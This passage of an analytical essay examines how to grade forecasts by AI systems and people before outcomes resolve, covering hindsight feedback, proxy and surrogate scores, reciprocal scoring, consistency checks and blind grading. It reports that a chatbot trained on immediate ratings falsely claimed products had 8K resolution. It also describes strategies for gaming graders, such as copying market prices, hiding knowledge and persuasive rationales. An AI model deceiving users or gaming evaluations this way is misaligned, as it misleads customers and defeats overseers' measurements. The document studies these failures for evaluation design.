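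### Feedback before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied advice whose value depends on what happens next. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product that met the requirement gave the customer positive utility, which was higher at lower prices. Buying nothing gave 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement gave −1.

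In the usual method, a simulated customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. As training continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two of the three products had 8K resolution when none did. In hindsight simulation, the customer rated the chatbot only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and satisfaction and utility rose together.

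The researchers also tested the trained models on 200 people, who rated the advice before and after learning how their choice had turned out:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received nearly identical ratings before the result was known, so an interim grade could not have shown which one gave better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings also did not correlate significantly with utility (p = 0.47).

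Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that immediate feedback contains a prediction. Customers who rate advice before seeing the result have to guess how their purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can improve its rating by making that guess more optimistic. Interim graders are in the same position when they estimate a probability after reading the rationale. With hindsight feedback, raters see a result first, so the adviser can't improve its rating by influencing their prediction. The simulated result may even be wrong, as long as it doesn't depend on what the adviser wrote.

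Hindsight simulation is harder to apply to forecasts. In the shopping task, a table recorded which products had which features, so the simulated result could be correct. For an unresolved event, the simulator has to draw outcomes using its own probability *m*. If the adviser gets a Brier score on these outcomes, its best report is *m*, so the training teaches it to copy the simulator's forecast. This can still be an improvement. If the simulator puts the 65% event at 60%, copying it worsens the adviser's expected Brier score by only 0.0025, compared with 0.0225 under the grader that favors confidence. But the simulator must not read the rationale. If it did, a persuasive rationale could raise *m*, and training would again reward the adviser for writing one.

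### Whether anyone has shown this for forecasts

Developers have started to use interim grades to train forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding grades for reasoning to rewards based on outcomes. The grades could come from a prompted judge, or from a reward model trained on experts' choices between pairs of rationales. Training on experts' choices could build the ACE raters' preference for longer rationales into the reward.

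No published study appears to show the whole sequence for forecasts, in which a grader favours some feature, training increases it, and Brier scores on resolved questions get worse. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which had a better result. It trained a forecasting model on grades from a language model that was not shown any outcomes. The forecaster searched the web in stages and summarised its evidence and current probability after each stage. The grader marked each stage on its searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and summary. A stage with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, scored −1 whatever its other merits.

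The researchers trained two versions of the model with different reinforcement learning methods, called PPO and GRPO, and tested them on questions that later resolved:

| Model | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions | Polymarket forecasts on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on grades | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| PPO version | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
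| GRPO version | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |

On questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, the trained models were on the correct side slightly less often than before, but they gave better probabilities, as measured by Brier score. A grader who rewards confidence has the opposite effect. The Polymarket differences are small enough to be luck, but the PPO version's gain on ForecastBench is less likely to be. Both trained versions also wrote longer reasoning, so length and accuracy increased together in this case.

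Unlike the ACE raters, this grader had the record of searches, which let it compare the forecaster's claims with what the forecaster had found, and a rubric that penalised changes in probability that the evidence didn't support. Accuracy might also fall with more training, as it did in the maths experiment after an initial rise, and a single comparison before and after training can't rule that out.

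Chai and colleagues also examined 150 forecasts on 30 questions and found that those with errors in the reasoning predicted the correct outcome about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning. But the errors may instead have had little effect on accuracy. This would count against grading the reasoning, because a model that learned to avoid them would get higher grades without forecasting much better. The better Brier scores favour Chai and colleagues' explanation, though 150 forecasts are too few to settle the question.

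### When better grades also mean better forecasts

The main objection to the Goodhart argument is that good reasoning persuades people too. The ACE raters mostly liked the features that went with accuracy, and other ratings tracked accuracy much better than their marks for single rationales did. The selection calculation gives quite different results with these other correlations:

| Choosing the best-rated of 16 | Correlation with accuracy | Expected gain in accuracy, in standard deviations |
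|---|---|---|
| ACE rationales | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Team Dynamics rationales | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Team Dynamics forecasters | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACE forecasters | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The last two rows use each forecaster's average rating over at least ten rationales and measure accuracy over many questions, so their standard deviations differ from those for single forecasts. A client who hires people on their average rating can therefore expect to do fairly well. The calculation may still be too favourable for ACE forecasters, because accuracy seemed to fall as ratings rose among the top third.

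The objection is right about light training on grades. The theorem from Shapira and colleagues applies to accuracy as much as to overconfidence, so a little training improves forecasts whenever more accurate drafts tend to get higher grades, even if the correlation is weak. A weak correlation isn't enough for heavy training, because the drafts with the very highest grades may have gotten them for something other than accuracy.

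The reporting example shows what heavy training requires. Unlimited pressure removes the scatter in the model's reports but adds a bias of *L*/(2*w*), so it improves accuracy only if

*L*/(2*w*) < *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the original reports around the true chance. In the example, the bias was 15 points and the scatter 10, so accuracy got worse. If *L* were 0.1, the bias would be only 5 points, and even unlimited training would help. Grades are therefore most useful for training a poor forecaster. As the forecaster improves, *s* shrinks, and a grader that once helped can begin to do harm without changing at all.

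The condition is harder to meet with a real grader, who doesn't know the true chance. If the grader believes the 65% event has a 72% chance, the adviser gets the highest grade by reporting 87%, so it learns both the grader's error and the grader's preference for confidence.

It also matters how easily an adviser can fake what the grader rewards. An adviser can add length, a firm tone or an invented citation without learning anything about the event. Finding a correct base rate in a source that the grader checks takes some research, and an adviser who does more of it to get a better grade will probably forecast better too.

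## Scoring the probability alone before the outcome is known

A persuasive rationale can't raise a grade that depends only on the probability. But while the outcome is unknown, the organiser needs something else to compare the probability with. Most methods use a reference forecast, such as a market price or the median of a crowd. They differ in where the reference comes from and what the forecaster knows about it. A few methods instead check whether the forecaster's own probabilities are consistent with each other.

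### The best report against a reference

Suppose an organiser gives a forecaster the mark

−(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is her report and *x* is the reference. She may not know *x* yet, so write E[*x*] for the value she expects it to have on average. Her expected mark is then

−(*p* − E[*x*])² − Var(*x*)

She can't change Var(*x*), the variance of the reference, which measures how much it scatters around its average. The other term is zero when *p* = E[*x*] and negative otherwise. So her best report is the value she expects the reference to have, even if she thinks the event has a different probability.

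A forecaster can be scored by the squared difference between her reported probability and a value *x*, with lower scores being better. The Brier score is the special case in which *x* is the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the event has probability *q*, she expects the outcome to equal *q* on average, so her best report is *q*. If *x* is a reference forecast instead, her best report is still *q* as long as she expects the reference forecast to equal *q* on average. If she expects it to be *b* higher, her best report is *q* + *b*, which makes her expected Brier score worse by *b*².

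*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version. Scoring a forecast by its squared distance from a reference is strictly proper if and only if the reference is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. Individual references can be wrong, since one that is equally likely to be 55% or 75% gives a forecaster who believes 65% the same incentive to report it as one that is always 65%.

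### When the crowd is wrong

Adviser A says 90%, adviser B says 65%, and the crowd median is 62%. The table compares each adviser's distance from the crowd median with their expected Brier score in two cases. In the first, the true chance is 65%, as before. In the second, the party leaders have privately agreed to pass the bill, which raises its true chance to 90%. A knows about the agreement, but the crowd doesn't.

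| | True chance 65% | True chance 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A's squared distance from the crowd | 0.0784 | 0.0784 |
| B's squared distance from the crowd | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| A's expected Brier score | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| B's expected Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.1525 |

B gets the better grade in both cases but deserves it only in the first. A's discovery doesn't change the grades because it doesn't affect the reference. If A knows what the crowd thinks, A can get the best grade by reporting 62%, but this worsens A's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.1684.

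Even a perfectly calibrated crowd can cause this problem. Suppose it gives a 62% probability to each of a hundred events, of which fifty have a true chance of 90% and fifty have a true chance of 34%. About 62 of them happen, so the crowd is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart has an expected Brier score of 0.157, against the crowd's 0.236. But the reference is 62% every time, so she gets the best grade by reporting 62% and hiding what she knows. The grade rewards honesty only if the reference is unbiased *given everything the forecaster knows*, and a crowd that knows less than she does can't meet that condition.

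The people who supply the reference also shouldn't read the forecasters' rationales, because A's story could pull the reference towards 90%, just as it could pull a judge's estimate.

### Copying the market price

A forecaster who can see the reference can get a perfect mark by copying it. An organiser can prevent this by collecting forecasts before showing anyone the price, or by using the price from a later date as the reference. A later price also helps a dissenter who is right, because the price may have moved towards their forecast by then. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that news of the agreement will come out in time, A expects a reference of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 62% = 76%. This gives A an incentive to report 76% instead of 62%, which is better but still 14 points too low.

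ForecastBench, the public benchmark for AI forecasters, provides evidence about both copying and later prices. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published code and data, explains how its tournament leaderboard scores them. Forecasters receive each question with the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Once the question resolves, the benchmark computes the Brier score of the forecast and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date. It then averages these differences, adds back the market's average Brier score, and converts the result to an index:

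index = 100 × (1 − √score)

Perfect foresight scores 100, and a Brier score of 0.25 converts to 50. On 3,175 resolved questions, the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the price from ten days earlier had 0.0843, so the later price was the better reference.

Dominus worked out what a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged, and compared it with the leaderboard of August 2026:

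| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi, an AI system | 76.6 |

Copying the market price would match or beat 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. Of the 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were clearly worse than the market price. None was clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and Cassi came close.

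Some systems seem to copy market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 were exactly equal to those prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the figures come from the benchmark's own team. Dominus warns that a close match with the market doesn't show how a system arrived at its forecast.

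A client who only wants an accurate probability has little reason to object to copying market prices, since they are usually good. But the client could have read those prices for free. The client pays for information that the market lacks, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish that from information the market already has.

Subtracting the market's Brier score doesn't solve this, because it shows who beat the market but leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the price is 62% and the event happens, so the market scores 0.1444. A's Brier score of 0.01 becomes a lead of 0.1344 over the market, and B's 0.1225 becomes a lead of 0.0219, so the gap between them is still 0.1125. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves that this holds whenever everyone answers the same questions, and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench.

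Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, instead measured how much adding a forecast improves a statistical model that already includes the price. Forecasts from leading language models improved it by about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026, while forecasts from 23 superforecasters improved it by about 0.09. The human figure comes from a single round in July 2024, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The measure also requires resolved questions, so a grader can't use it to tell in advance which forecasters who disagree with the price know something.

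ForecastBench scores forecasts after the outcomes are known, so a well-informed forecaster who disagrees with the displayed price can beat one who copies it. If an organiser instead graded the same forecasts before resolution by their distance from that price, the copier would get the maximum score of 100, and the superforecasters would lose points for every correction they made to the price.

### Proxy scores from other people's forecasts

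Forecasters can't copy a reference that doesn't exist yet. Witkowski and colleagues built one from the forecasts themselves, using the third season of the ACE tournament. They took the average forecast *m* on each question and moved it away from 50%:

reference = *m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²)

They did this because an average is often too close to 50% when people have different information. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads. Each should give a 68% chance of heads on the next toss, so their average is 68%. But someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%. If the two people had watched the same toss, 68% would be right. The correct adjustment therefore depends on how much information people share, and an organiser usually has to estimate the adjustment from earlier questions.

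The wrong adjustment can reverse a ranking. If the crowd averages 66%, within a point of the true chance of 65%, the formula gives a reference of 79%. A's penalty is then 0.012 and B's is 0.020, so A gets the better grade despite being overconfident. If the crowd averages 62%, the reference is 73%, and B still gets the better grade.

The researchers tested how well this reference identifies good forecasters. They took 210 pairs of people who had both forecast at least 60 of the same questions, and tried to pick the better forecaster in each pair using between one and 30 of those questions, once with the outcomes and once with only the reference. They checked both choices against the outcomes of 30 other questions. Because that check is noisy, they estimated how often each method was truly right. With 30 questions, they estimated that they had picked the better forecaster about 82% of the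 time using the outcomes and about 73% using the reference.

With four questions or fewer, the reference did slightly better than the outcomes. For example, if an event has a true chance of 65%, its outcome favours A 65% of the time, but a crowd estimate of 62% always favours B. Luck in the outcomes averages out over many questions, but errors in the reference may not.

Outcomes can take a long time to show which forecaster is better. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 100 questions. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 points only 78% of the time. In a contest with 300 people, whose errors ranged from almost nothing to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities and got nearly the same score, while some of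 the many less accurate ones got lucky and scored better. Scoring against a reference forecast removes this kind of luck, so it is most useful when few questions have resolved.

The ACE forecasters did not know that anyone would score them this way. The test therefore shows that a proxy score can identify good forecasters who report honestly, but not that they would stay honest if their pay depended on the score.

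### Surrogate scores for noisy references

A reference can also be a simple yes or no. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the event happens. For an event with a true chance of 65%, the reference is yes with probability

0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.59

If the organiser treats this reference as the outcome, the best report is 59%, so the errors pull honest forecasts towards 50%. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this bias by changing the score. Let *S*₁ be the forecast's Brier score if the event happens and *S*₀ its Brier score if it doesn't. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the reference is no when the event happens, and *e*₀ the chance that it is yes when the event doesn't happen. The corrected scores are

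if the reference is yes: [(1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)

if the reference is no: [(1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)

With both error rates at 20%, the two advisers get these scores:

| | Reference is yes (59%) | Reference is no (41%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.257 | 1.077 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.0225 | 0.5225 | 0.2275 |

The expected scores equal the Brier scores that A and B could expect from the real outcome, so an honest report is again the best one. The correction works by exaggerating the scores. When the reference is yes, A gets a score below zero, which is better than any real Brier score and makes up for the times when the reference is mistakenly no.

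Exaggeration makes the scores noisier. In this example, the variance of A's score is three times as high as with real outcomes, so the organiser needs about three times as many questions to measure A's average score as precisely. If the reference were wrong 40% of the time, the variance would be 27 times as high as with real outcomes. At 50%, the reference would contain no information and the formula would divide by zero.

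In practice the organiser has neither the reference nor its error rates. Liu and colleagues create the reference by picking another forecaster at random and drawing yes or no, using that person's forecast as the probability of yes. They estimate the error rates from everyone's forecasts on many similar questions. The organiser also has to know whether most of the events will happen, because otherwise they could not tell an honest crowd from one in which everyone reported the opposite of their beliefs.

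The main weakness is the assumption that forecasters' information is independent given the outcome, so that they make separate mistakes. Forecasters who read the same wrong article make the same mistake. Their agreement can make the reference look more reliable than it is, and a dissenter who knows the article is wrong gets a poor score. Language models trained on much the same text may be especially prone to this. Liu and colleagues also assume that the questions are similar, as when people predict which of a journal's studies other researchers could replicate. A mix of questions about elections, oil prices and epidemics fits that assumption less well.

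Liu and colleagues tested their method on 14 sets of human forecasts, and it reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other methods that work without outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the method to forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate. The method suits these forecasts because many findings will never be retested.

### Reciprocal scoring

In the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) make predicting other forecasters an explicit part of the task. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks both the same questions. Each person's reward depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The method is meant for questions that will never resolve or will take decades, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

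The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other group to research the question well can best predict its answer by doing the same. But forecasters can also agree on an answer without careful research. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three forecasters win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all enter zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does serious modelling, and expects such modelling to lead to the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

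Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which the method can fail:

- Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. Recruiting people with good records makes this less likely.
- Forecasters may ignore information that they think the other group lacks. Large groups help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
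- Forecasters may be lazy. One proposed remedy is a contest within each team for the best rationale, with outside judges. This would bring back the problem of persuasive writing.
- Friends in different groups may agree on their answers. Organisers can keep the membership secret or use more than two groups.

The second problem can be made worse by each forecaster having to consider how the others will respond to it. Suppose public evidence points to 60%, and each forecaster also has equally strong private evidence. One forecaster's private evidence points to 70%, so her honest estimate is 65%. She expects the others' private evidence to point to 65% on average. Their honest forecasts would then average 62.5%, halfway between that and 60%, so her best report is 62.5%. But if the others reason the same way, her best report becomes 61.25%, and each further round of reasoning halves the remaining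 distance from 60%. If everyone cares only about the prize, they all end up reporting 60% and ignoring their private evidence.

Karger and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical model by assuming there is no public evidence to converge on. They also assume forecasters care somewhat about the truth for its own sake. In the example, a forecaster who gives the truth and the prize equal weight, and expects others to do the same, reports 63.3%. Sharing evidence within a team should reduce the problem further, because less of the evidence remains private.

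Real people may not reason this far. In the first of two studies, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities that researchers could check within a month, including oil prices and Covid-19 cases. Some competed for prizes based on the outcomes, some competed for prizes based on closeness to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and some entered a random draw. The table shows their errors in standard deviations, relative to the average of the random-draw group, so lower numbers are better.

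| Basis of the prize | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Real outcomes (superforecasters themselves) | −0.87 | −0.83 |

The medians for reciprocal scoring and scoring against real outcomes are nearly identical (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which also counted participants' estimates of how high or low each quantity might go, scoring against real outcomes produced somewhat better forecasts (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring was clearly better than no incentive on both measures. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes ordinary people try harder. It is less informative about dissenters with private information, since few online participants will have known anything about oil prices that superforecasters did not.

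The second study shows that reciprocal scoring can't guarantee accurate forecasts. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under thirteen policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the number had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Nobody can check the effects of policies the government never adopted. The two teams had read many of the same models and news stories, so they could agree closely and still be wrong in the same direction.

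After the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15%. Most skilled forecasters therefore seem to have treated the task as ordinary forecasting, although this evidence is self-reported. People might second-guess each other more in a contest with larger prizes, and an AI system trained on thousands of such rewards almost certainly would.

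### Contradictions between forecasts

An organiser can also check a forecaster's probabilities against each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing by June and a 50% chance of passing by December. These can't both be right, because a bill that passes by June has also passed by December. The table shows the total Brier score for these two answers and the total for answering 55% to both questions.

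| What happens | 60% and 50% | 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes by June | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| It passes between July and December | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| It does not pass by December | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The second pair of answers scores better *whatever happens*. The organiser therefore doesn't need a market, a crowd or an opinion about the bill to know today that the forecaster has lost accuracy for no reason.

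A bettor could exploit the same mistake. At the forecaster's odds, a ticket that pays £1 if the bill passes by December costs 50p, and one that pays £1 if it does not pass by June costs 40p. At least one ticket will pay, so a bettor who buys both spends 90p and gets back £1 or £2. Daniel Paleka and colleagues use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent language models' forecasts are.

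Related questions can also test a story. In A's story, which has a 38% chance of coming true, the opposition leader resigns (50%), the successor supports the bill (80%) and parliament passes it. The organiser can ask A how likely the bill is to pass if the leader stays. Suppose A says 40%. Even if the bill were certain to pass under a successor who opposed it, its total chance would be at most

0.38 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.68

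A's own answers therefore rule out A's 90%. B could give the same answers about the leader and the successor, and add that the bill has a 70% chance under a hostile successor. B's total would then be 0.38 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.65, which matches B's forecast.

But A can repair the contradiction without becoming more accurate. If A gives the bill a 90% chance of passing when the leader stays and a 70% chance under a hostile successor, the total is 0.38 + 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.90. A is now consistent, but the forecast is still 25 points too high and its expected Brier score is still 0.29. Someone who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance also passes the simplest check. Consistency checks can prove that a set of forecasts contains an error, but passing them is weak evidence that the forecasts are right. They work best when forecasters don't know which related questions are coming and so can't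 adjust their answers in advance.

### Predictable changes of mind

A forecaster's probabilities should also fit together over time. Suppose B gives the bill 65% today and expects a committee to vote on it next week. There is a 60% chance that the committee will approve it, which would raise B's forecast to 75%, and a 40% chance that the committee will reject it, which would lower the forecast to 50%. The average of the possible future forecasts is

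0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 50% = 65%

which equals the present one. This is the martingale property. If B expected to be at 75% next week on average, B would already have reason to say 75% today. A rational forecaster will change their mind but can't predict in which direction.

The martingale property is closely related to calibration. If the outcome serves as the later forecast, counted as 0% or 100%, the property requires that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The martingale test uses a later forecast instead of the outcome, so an organiser can run it while the questions are still open.

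He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure for language models. They fit a straight line through many forecasts:

change in forecast = *M* × earlier forecast + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern that resembles confirmation bias. A negative slope means that forecasts tend to move towards the middle, which suggests that the initial forecasts were too extreme.

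The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, on controversial opinions from an online debating forum, and on whether a conference would accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. On forecasting questions *M* averaged 0.037, which means that a forecast that started 10 points higher moved up 0.37 points more at each step of the reasoning, and this effect can accumulate over a long chain. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 values of *M* was clearly different from zero.

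On the forecasting questions, combinations with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. But the models were poor forecasters. The fitted Brier score was only slightly better than 0.25 at a slope of zero, and worse than 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. Some of the instructions also told the models to defend their first opinion, which could produce both a steep slope and a bad forecast. For the conference papers, He and colleagues found no such link between slope and accuracy.

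Their scores also depend on a grader's reading of the text. They considered the models' stated probabilities unreliable, so they instead had GPT-4o judge from each step of the reasoning how strongly the model seemed to believe something. Two people who repeated some of these judgments mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but confident wording could still have affected all three. An organiser who collects numerical forecasts every week can avoid this by applying the test directly to the numbers.

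The organiser should look at the average change as well as the slope. A forecaster whose probabilities all fall by five points every week has a slope of zero, although anyone could predict next week's forecasts. Similarly, if A starts at 90% on many events with a true chance of 65% and then follows the evidence, A's forecasts will fall on average, and the organiser may notice this well before the events resolve.

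A can avoid this by refusing to update. Forecasts that stay at 90% until the last day have no predictable changes, and neither do forecasts that move at random. If the organiser rewards forecasters for passing the test, the easiest way to pass is to ignore the news. Comparing the same forecasts with a later market price penalises that strategy when the market moves and the forecaster does not.

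## Hiding the rationale from the grader

Many questions have no market price or crowd median to serve as a reference. For these, an organiser can ask a grader to estimate the probability and compare the forecast with that estimate. The forecaster's rationale may sway the grader, so the organiser can hide it until the grader has written down an estimate.

No published study appears to have tested this kind of blind grading on forecasts, with either human or model graders. The closest evidence comes from people and models judging other things, such as summaries, maths answers and computer tasks, so the case for using it on forecasts is partly an inference.

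### What to show the grader

| The grader sees | Bias this removes | Information this loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number | The pull of length, detail, tone and story | Evidence that only the forecaster found |
| Only the rationale | The pull of a high or extreme number | Overconfidence that shows only in the number |
| Both at once | None | None |
| The number, then the rationale | The pull of the rationale on the first grade | None by the end |

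A grader who sees only the probability has to forecast the event too, and the grade can't be more accurate than that forecast. Graders who see only the rationale, as ACE raters did, avoid this problem. But forecasters often mention their probability in the text, so the organiser has to edit it out, and phrases such as "almost certain" still reveal it.

A grader who sees the probability and the rationale together has all the information, but the organiser can't tell whether a good grade reflects the probability or the writing. Showing the probability first and the rationale afterwards takes longer, but lets the organiser tell which it was.

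### Grading in two stages

The sequence could work like this:

1. The grader reads the question and the resolution rule, researches the event and records a probability, without seeing anything from the forecaster.
2. The organiser locks that probability and shows the forecaster's number. The grader grades it, for example by the squared distance between the two probabilities.
3. The organiser shows the rationale. The grader checks its claims and records a second probability. The grader may also revise the grade, but has to give a reason.
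4. The organiser keeps both probabilities, both grades and the reason.

Suppose the grader first gives the parliamentary bill a 60% chance, then reads adviser A's story and moves to 80%. Lower penalties are better:

| | Grader's probability | Penalty for A's 90% | Penalty for B's 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading A's rationale | 60% | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| After reading it | 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |

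A's rationale cut A's penalty by 0.08 and raised B's by 0.02, which was enough to put A ahead. If the true chance is 65%, only the first grades ranked the advisers correctly. The example also shows why one grader shouldn't read A's rationale and then grade B. Using a separate grader for each forecast would avoid this.

The organiser needs the grader's probabilities as well as the grades. A grader who moved from 80% to 100% would give A's 90% forecast a penalty of 0.01 both times, so the grades alone would hide a change of 20 points. Some of a grader's change may also come from seeing A's forecast rather than the rationale. If a grader moved from 60% to 80%, but would have gone to 65% just from seeing A's 90%, the rationale accounts for only 15 of the 20 points. Asking the grader for another probability between the second and third steps would separate the two effects.

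A large change may be justified, since A may have told the grader something important. One way to check the stated reason is to apply Bayes' rule. Moving from 60% to 80% raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 4:1, a factor of about 2.7. The grader should move that far only for evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely to turn up if the bill is going to pass as if it is going to fail. News that the opposition leader has resigned might be strong enough, but A's prediction that the leader *will* resign isn't, because A could write that whether the bill is going to pass or fail.

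The organiser also has to decide which grade counts. If rewards depend only on the first grade, forecasters have no incentive to write persuasively, but they also have none to share what they found. If rewards depend only on the second, forecasters can again gain by writing persuasively. A reasonable compromise is to let the second grade replace the first only when the grader cites a new fact that someone else can check as the reason for the change.

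### Whether the first estimate protects the grader

Research alone may not protect a grader from persuasion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, four language models used tools to check whether AI agents had completed computer tasks. Each model judged each task three times without a note and three times with a note claiming that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. False notes overturned up to 40% of a model's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

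In most of their mistaken changes (67% for one and 75% for the other), the two Claude models investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. After longer investigations, the Claude models changed correct verdicts somewhat more often, while the two open-weight models did so less often. Having a grader record its conclusion before seeing anyone else's would at least preserve a correct one, although what it then saw could still influence its second grade. The researchers didn't test this approach.

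The wording of the notes also mattered in a related test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note stating that the work contained a particular error changed the model's assessment far more than one asking it to check for that error. An organiser could therefore turn a rationale into questions before the second stage. For example, "the resignation makes passage almost certain" could become "Has the opposition leader resigned?", so that the grader looks up the fact without being given the conclusion.

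A model grader may also stick too closely to its own first grade. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points.

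The prompt also included the attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect. In a separate test on company data with human labels, similar information about an earlier verdict prevented 48% of the corrections the model would otherwise have made. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' scoring test, neither a warning to ignore the information nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total effect.

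If forecast graders behave similarly, the gap between the two grades will understate the rationale's influence. If the grader is a model, the organiser can run the second stage in a new conversation that contains the rationale but not the first grade. People can't forget their first grade, so the organiser would need a second person for that stage. Either way, the organiser has to compare the two answers to find the reason for any difference.

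Rationales can also raise some grades and lower others while barely changing the average. When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments for answers to general-knowledge questions, the average rating over all the answers hardly changed. But 30% of the answers received a higher rating with the argument than without it, and 27% received a lower one. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so some of these differences are due to chance. An organiser should still record the size of each change as well as the average.

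### Hiding the author

Removing the forecaster's name is the simplest form of partial hiding. *SGHA* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research problems, shows how to do it. The researchers froze all the proposals before grading began and hid which method had produced each one. Five models from different companies then scored them. The researchers used the key matching proposals to methods only after all the scores were in.

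The named source of a text can strongly affect whether a model agrees with it. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with identical text fell from 95% to 15% when its stated source changed.

But removing the name also hides the forecaster's record, which is the best guide to their skill. In the ACE tournament, Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and in the next, after adjusting for how many questions they answered. The organiser can keep the record available to the grader by replacing the name with a short summary of past scores.

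A model that grades its own forecasts may recognise its own writing, so hiding the name isn't enough. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models compare their own answers about long passages with other models' answers. Models were much more likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they recognised them as their own (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words of a model's answer with synonyms made the model recognise its answers less often and choose the right answer more often.

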